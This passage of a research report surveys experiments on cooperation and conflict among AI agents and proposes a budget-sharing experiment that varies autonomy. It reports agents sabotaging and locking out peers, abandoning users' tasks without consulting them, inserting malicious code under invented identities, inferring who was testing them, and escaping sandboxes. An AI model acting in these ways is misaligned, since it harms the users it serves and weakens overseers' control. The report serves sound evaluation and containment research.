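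The prompts told the models what attitude to adopt, so these results show which strategies succeed but not which ones a model would choose. GPT-4o wrote all the code in the original study, but in the newer one each company's own model wrote it. A strategy could do better or worse because of how a model programmed it. GPT-5.4 Mini is also a small model for its generation, which makes it an imperfect successor to GPT-4o.

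### Three agents and one codebase

The translation experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 used stronger models in a realistic workspace. The three copies of a model worked on separate virtual machines, and the Python program ran on a fourth. Each copy had full administrator access. Their target languages were different (Rust, Go and TypeScript), so at most one copy could succeed.

Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model. It sorted the endings into four types:

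- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all agreed to stop, or agreed on another way to settle the matter.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

*When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that every model tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them, but the conflicts ended differently. Force settled the conflict in 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6, and dozens of other runs with those two models never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. With 120 runs, sampling error could put the true rate anywhere from about 94% to almost 100%, so chance can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and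 the oldest models.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic counted some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent won by locking the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Counting the runs with any lockout would show how often the agents used force, which matters to anyone whose work stops while an agent is locked out. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent noted that revoking access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable.

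The truces also differed in their effects on users. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents left the decision to a human. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held the performance contest described earlier, and the losers abandoned the translations their users had ordered. The Rust agent, which expected to win, called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favoured Rust.

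The agents could satisfy only one of the three users. The problem is that they chose which one without consulting the users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical reading of the experiment, argues that agreement among the agents doing a task should not determine whether the task is complete.

The same critique notes that Anthropic deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents administrator access. The experiment therefore shows how such conflicts unfold, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. The agents also started with no arrangement, so the experiment tested whether they could make peace, not whether they would stick to an existing arrangement.

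It also doesn't show that greater capability caused the peace. A LessWrong post about Anthropic's report speculates that the company deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

Another experiment in the report shows why it helps to look at how agents avoid failure. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17–36% for other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even Mythos 5 did worse in a group. The agents had no reason to defect, and the improvement was in sharing and using information.

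In the other, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of them made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes accepted. So when newer models conflict less than older ones, the reason may be that their agents have stopped working together.

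### The missing evidence on autonomy

None of these comparisons shows what happens when people give the same model more freedom. In the codebase conflict, for example, all the models had the same access and worked for four hours. No published experiment appears to hold the model fixed, vary human approval, permissions or the length of unsupervised work, and measure whether agents keep to a cooperative arrangement.

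The closest evidence comes from *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varied agents' memory by letting them see between 0 and 80 past rounds. The table shows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by models that didn't write out their reasoning.

| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
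| 80 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less with a longer memory, although in theory memory should help agents keep cooperating by letting them recognise and punish defectors. The paper suggests that agents retaliate systematically when they reason in writing, whereas without written reasoning their cooperation collapses more erratically. GPT-OSS-20B's results did vary widely, averaging 30.5% with a standard deviation of 27.6 points when 40 rounds were visible.

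The other two models' perfect scores don't prove that more memory is safe for them, since they may not have used the history at all. A record of past moves is also more limited than the notes a working agent might write and edit between sessions.

Anthropic's game-building experiment varied who divided up the work. Some groups could form their own teams, some had prescribed roles, and others had a "CEO" agent whose assignments the others had to follow. The changes made little difference. But *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the CEO had no power to cancel work or control a budget. The experiment therefore changed what agents were told about authority more than it changed their actual authority.

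Anthropic also removed the private channel between agents selling the same product, and the agents kept matching prices. That test changed only one freedom, private communication, and involved a form of cooperation that harmed customers. No one has tested whether extra freedom is riskier for a stronger model, as it was in the hypothetical example where breakdowns rose from 7% to 30%.

### Why the results conflict

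Part of the disagreement comes from how the agents understood their goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, so each model had to supply one. Ordinary models may have assumed that they should be helpful, and reasoning models that they should solve for the highest payoff. CoopEval told models to maximise their own points, and most of them defected when nothing supported cooperation. But instructions can't explain all of the disagreement, because when Yadav and colleagues told agents to maximise the group's revenue, o3 still completed far fewer tasks than the less capable o3-mini.

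Repetition also affects whether better reasoning leads to cooperation. A self-interested agent that reasons well should defect in a one-round dilemma. In a long game with no known end, it may find that cooperating serves it better, as Kang's agents did when they planned ahead. The fishing simulation also rewards skill, because agents have to work out how much they can take without emptying the lake. Stronger reasoners will therefore tend to look less cooperative in tests that rely on one-round games and more cooperative in tests that require planning.

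Two studies with similar methods reached conflicting results, and the number and type of partners help to explain why. Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperative strategies usually survived, whereas Willis and colleagues found in their later simulation of 512 users that selfish strategies took over in large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the way successful players spread could be responsible. The number of players in each game seems at least as likely an explanation, because punishing a defector in a large group also hurts everyone else. Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve players always met in pairs, for 1,000 rounds, while Willis and colleagues put up to 64 players in one 20-round game.

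Cooperation also depends on which models interact. GPT-4o almost always cooperated with its own copies, but cooperated less and less when it played with o1. Anthropic's codebase experiment used only copies of Claude models, so it can't show whether Mythos 5 would make peace with another company's agent that kept attacking.

The most discouraging results come from some of the oldest models, the early reasoning models o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The 2026 tests of their successors don't show a general collapse of cooperation. The difference between o1's 16% and Mythos 5's 98% doesn't show that cooperation has risen either, because the first figure measures single choices in a game where defecting always had the higher payoff, and the second measures how four-hour conflicts ended, including some in which one agent had already locked the others out.

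## What would a complete experiment look like?

The design below would fill the gap by giving the same agents more freedom and recording whether they keep an agreement. It is a proposal that nobody has run, and its numbers are illustrative.

### Five agents and one budget

Five agents each work for a different principal and share one computing service, which supplies 500 credits a day on average. Each unit of a principal's work uses one credit. Before work starts, the agents exchange messages and agree on a daily quota for each agent. They then work for at least 20 simulated days. From day 20 on, each day has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so the agents never know which day is the last. The measurements cover the first 20 days.

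Suppose the agents settle on 100 credits each. The service lets an agent exceed its quota by up to 20 credits, but each extra credit cuts the next day's supply by three, and all five agents share the cut equally. An agent that takes 20 extra credits therefore gains 20 units of work today and loses 12 tomorrow, a net gain of 8. If all five do this, each gains 20 units today and loses 60 tomorrow.

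On about one day in five, an agent has urgent work that is worth double, which raises the profit from the same breach to 28. Urgent work also gives agents a reason to transfer credits to one another.

The supply varies at random by up to 100 credits a day, so a low supply doesn't prove that anyone overdrew. An agent can spend 5 credits to see what one partner drew the day before. Any three agents can vote to suspend another for a day, and the suspended agent loses about 100 credits. An agent that overdraws on an ordinary day therefore loses more than it gains, on average, if overdrawing leads to a suspension more than 8% of the time. On an urgent day, the threshold is 28%.

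The experiment has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | Supervision | Memory and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all | A scripted approver checks every action | Summaries from the experimenter, public messages |
| Approve transfers | The approver checks only transfers of credits | Same |
| Audit | No approval, but an auditor reports breaches to the principals every five days | Same |
| Free | None | Agents keep their own notes and can message privately |

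The approver refuses four out of five requests that exceed a quota, to imitate a person who doesn't read every request carefully. Moving from Audit to Free changes three things at once. If breaches rise sharply at that step, follow-up runs should start from the Audit level and make each change separately.

The models are three generations of one family, for example Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and one model from another company. Each model plays in three kinds of group:

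- **Copies:** five copies of the tested model.
- **Mixed:** three copies and two other companies' models, the same two in every mixed group.
- **Exploiter:** four copies and a script that overdraws whenever the supply is already low.

The mixed groups help show how unequal abilities affect cooperation, a topic on which Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites research. The experiment includes an exploiter because an agent that lets others take advantage of it isn't much use to its principal. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* also calls for agents that achieve mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present.

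| Factor | Conditions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Approve all, Approve transfers, Audit, Free | 4 |
| Model | Oldest, middle, newest, other company | 16 combinations |
| Partners | Copies, mixed, exploiter | 48 combinations |
| Runs | 60 of each combination | 2,880 groups |

Sixty runs per combination is about enough to detect an interaction between autonomy and capability as large as the 22-point one in the earlier hypothetical example.

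### The order of work

1. **Check comprehension.** Separate copies of each model calculate what a breach would do to the agent's own work and to the group's, using new numbers each time. If a model gets fewer than 90% right, its breaches are weak evidence of unwillingness.
2. **Run scripted players.** Five honest scripts show whether agents can keep their quotas and still get a reasonable amount of work done. An idle script that never draws any credits shows whether the measures reward doing nothing.
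3. **Run a pilot.** A few groups at the extreme levels reveal faults in the software and the cost of a run. Their data don't count towards the results.
4. **Write down predictions.** The researchers register the expected breach rates, the decision rule and the reasons for excluding a run.
5. **Do the main runs.** The older generations go first, so that the researchers can use their results to predict the newest model's rates before testing it. The software saves the state of every group at the end of day 10.
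6. **Add disruptions.** The researchers restart some saved groups and halve the supply for three days, replace one agent with a stronger model, or take the approver offline.
7. **Search for profitable breaches.** In other saved groups, scripts and a strong model take over one agent's place and try to earn more than it did.
8. **Repeat the test in disguise.** The newest model faces the same incentives at the Approve all and Free levels, in a setting that looks like ordinary work.

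The idle script guards against a common kind of fault, in which an agent scores well by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses would pass 38% of the airline tasks in one well-known benchmark, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In the budget experiment, an idle agent would never breach its quota, so breach rates should always appear next to the amount of work finished.

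The honest scripts matter because an impossible task can lead agents to break rules. When the UK's AISI tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, a mistake in some prompts made the agents believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI's *Incident Report* lists this among the likely causes of the serious misconduct that followed, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

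The main runs could follow the design of Chen and colleagues' CollabSim, which reads each experiment's conditions from a configuration file, checks every action against a list of permitted ones, and logs what agents saw and did. The researchers should run the 12 combinations for each model in random order. Otherwise, a change in the model provider's service halfway through could look like an effect of autonomy.

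The disguise has to cover more than the agents' names. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that used domain names in its network settings to work out which organisation was testing it, and inferred an employee's full name from a username. Removing every such detail may not work either, because an empty environment is also a clue. The researchers had asked this agent to investigate, so an agent busy with its principal's work might notice less. It would still make sense to have a separate copy of the model investigate the setting before the disguised repeat.

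### The decision rule

The primary measure is the number of breaches per opportunity. A breach is a completed draw above the agent's current quota, and an opportunity is one day on which one agent could profit by doing so. Five agents over 20 days have 100 opportunities. Counting stops at a group's first breach, so no group contributes more than one breach. In exploiter groups, only the four tested agents count.

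The secondary measures are:

- attempted breaches, including those the approver refused;
- the restricted mean survival time;
- recovery after each disruption;
- the largest gain that any exploiter found;
- the work finished for each principal;
- the share of groups that agreed on quotas at all.

The last one is necessary because a group without an agreement has no quotas to breach, so a level where many groups never agree could otherwise look safe.

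The main comparison is between Approve all and Free, in groups made up of copies of the newest model. The researchers also have to decide in advance how large an increase in breaches they would tolerate. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends registering this tolerance, called an equivalence margin, along with the main outcomes and the conditions for stopping a run. Suppose the margin is 2 extra breaches per 1,000 opportunities.

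- If the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below 2, the result supports stability.
- If the whole interval is above 2, the result counts against stability.
- If the interval includes 2, the question stays open.

Over 100 opportunities, a margin of 2 per 1,000 means about 18 more groups in every 100 could have a breach. That is a loose standard, and a company handling something more valuable than computing credits would want a stricter one.

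A finding that cooperation is stable should also depend on two later steps, the search for an exploiter and the disguised repeat. If the search finds an exploiter that reliably profits at the Free level, the agents are keeping an agreement that their incentives don't protect. If the disguised repeat leads to a different conclusion, its result is the better guide to ordinary use. The same rule applies separately to mixed groups, since copies may treat each other unusually well. All other comparisons are secondary and need Holm's correction.

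### Three invented results

The results in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| | Breaches, Approve all | Breaches, Free | Increase per 1,000 opportunities (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 1 of 60 groups | 3 of 60 groups | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.3) | Supports stability |
| Result B | 1 of 60 groups | 30 of 60 groups | 6.7 (4.4 to 9.7) | Counts against it |
| Result C | 1 of 60 groups | 10 of 60 groups | 1.7 (0.4 to 3.2) | Open |

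In result B, groups at the Free level had 30 breaches in about 4,350 opportunities, or 6.9 per 1,000. Those at the Approve all level had one in about 5,970, or 0.2 per 1,000. The approver refuses four out of five excessive requests, so one completed breach suggests about five attempts, or 0.8 per 1,000. Agents under supervision therefore also seem to have tried less often, so refusals alone don't explain the difference. Counting the attempts in the log would confirm or refute this.

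Result C would be significant in an ordinary test, because its interval excludes zero. Breaches became more common, but the data don't show whether the increase is larger than the researchers would tolerate. If the true increase is 1.7, showing that it is below 2 would take more than ten times as many groups. It may be better to leave the question open or look for a more sensitive test, such as one with a more capable exploiter.

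Result A supports stability only under the chosen margin. With a margin of 1 per 1,000, it too would have left the question open. Even if none of the 60 groups at the Free level had a breach, the true share of groups with breaches could be nearly 5%.

### What it would cost, and what to cut

Companies charge for models by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. *Risky-Bench* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of about 20 turns each used roughly 100 million input and 50 million output tokens, or about 5,000 and 2,500 per turn. If each agent in the budget experiment takes four turns a day and a run lasts 24 days on average, a group of five needs 480 turns, which would use about 2.4 million input and 1.2 million output tokens.

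Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. A group would therefore cost about $34, and all 2,880 groups about $97,000. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes, which would bring the total down to about $2,400. (Its price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so agents would need to keep their histories short.)

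These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. For two of its seven models, *Risky-Bench* reports costs about half of what its own token counts and prices imply. Longer simulations can cost far more. *FutureSim* (2026) puts a single run at about $50 with one model and $150 with another. At those prices, 2,880 runs would cost $144,000 to $432,000. The pilot is the best source of a realistic figure. If the disguised repeat involves programming, it needs its own estimate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding used over a thousand times as many tokens as simpler coding tasks, and that the most expensive problems varied most from run to run.

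A small team should first cut the two middle levels of autonomy, which the main comparison doesn't use. This halves the number of groups. The team could also drop the middle generation, the other company's model and the mixed groups. That leaves two levels of autonomy, two models and two kinds of partner, for a total of 8 combinations and 480 groups, which would cost about $16,000 at Opus 5.5 prices. The team could still estimate the interaction between autonomy and capability, but the results would apply only to one company's models cooperating mostly with their own copies.

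Cutting the number of runs per combination is worse, because even 20 runs without a breach would be compatible with breaches in up to 14% of groups. Shortening the runs would miss breakdowns that happen late, but it is more attractive because it could save a lot of computation. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports that when agents may exchange more messages, their token use often grows faster than the number of messages, so halving a run could save more than half its tokens.

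*EarlyEval* (2026) describes another way to save money, which is to stop a run once a program can predict how it will end. This greatly reduced token use on three benchmarks while largely preserving the agents' scores. The method suits a stability test less well, because a predictor trained mostly on peaceful runs might stop a group just before a rare breach. Stopping after a breach is safer because it leaves the primary measure unchanged, although researchers can't see whether the group would have recovered.

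*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from AISI, provides free tools for running agents in isolation, and AISI has also published a playbook on the computing systems that support such tests. The comprehension check, the scripted players and the written predictions cost little compared with the main runs, so there is no good reason to cut them.

### Containing the agents

The main runs need little containment because the software can reject any action other than sending messages, drawing or transferring credits, inspecting a partner, and voting. The disguised repeat is riskier if it gives agents real tools, such as files and code execution.

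In its cybersecurity test, AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations without breaking out of its sandbox. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes other cases in which containment did fail: OpenAI models escaped through a vulnerable piece of software, and test environments at Meta and Anthropic gave models internet access by mistake.

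Containment also helps keep runs statistically independent. One agent in AISI's test left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that agents in later runs found and used, so those runs were no longer independent. If an agent in the budget experiment left a note explaining how to overdraw without getting caught, one discovery could lead to breaches in dozens of groups. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, communication only through intended channels, and a strict list of permitted network addresses. The guidance is voluntary, but Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed on securing such test environments. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*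 adds that each run should have new credentials.

Agents must be able to exceed their quotas, since the experiment measures whether they do. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, suggests allowing this safely by placing one boundary inside another. Agents can break rules within the inner sandbox while researchers watch, and an outer boundary that the agents can't alter protects real systems. The researchers stop a run if something threatens the outer boundary, if the run reaches a limit set in advance, or if they can no longer monitor it properly.

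Lu also recommends keeping the monitor's findings from the agents, who might otherwise learn what the researchers are looking for. The auditor's reports at the Audit level, by contrast, are part of the experiment and go to the simulated principals.

Switching off the five agents may not end a run, because an agent may have scheduled a draw for the next morning, passed work to another program, or set up a task that starts when the agent goes silent. Lu's solution is to record everything an agent starts, then cancel it all and withdraw the agent's access. The researchers have to disable any task that starts when an agent goes silent before they stop that agent.

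According to *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a claim of containment requires a record that the relevant control was active during the run, so reporting that a sandbox existed isn't enough. For the budget experiment, this would mean saving the network settings and a log of blocked connections with each group's results.

### What to publish

Published tests of agents often leave out details that others would need to repeat them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on five things:

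- the exact version of the test;
- the software and instructions around the model;
- the model's settings and the date of the runs;
- the cost;
- a count of each type of failure.

The eight papers about agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none reported the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so someone else might get somewhat different numbers. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in ten benchmarks, none of which met every item on their reporting checklist.

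*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) would also record how often people intervened and distinguish between what agents attempted, what they completed and what complied with policy. The report template in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes the agents' autonomy level, memory and tools.

Tests of cooperation should also let readers see every agreement the agents reached, who could read which messages, which models played together, and what each agent could have gained by a breach. The log should link agents' messages and plans to the actions that follow, as *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) does. A reader could then check whether a breach on day 14 began with a private message on day 12.

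The researchers should publish the combinations that showed no effect, the predictions that failed and the exploiters that found no profit. They have reason to hold back only the disguised setting, because future models could learn to recognise it from their training data. They could publish half of its scenarios and keep the other half to test the next generation of models.
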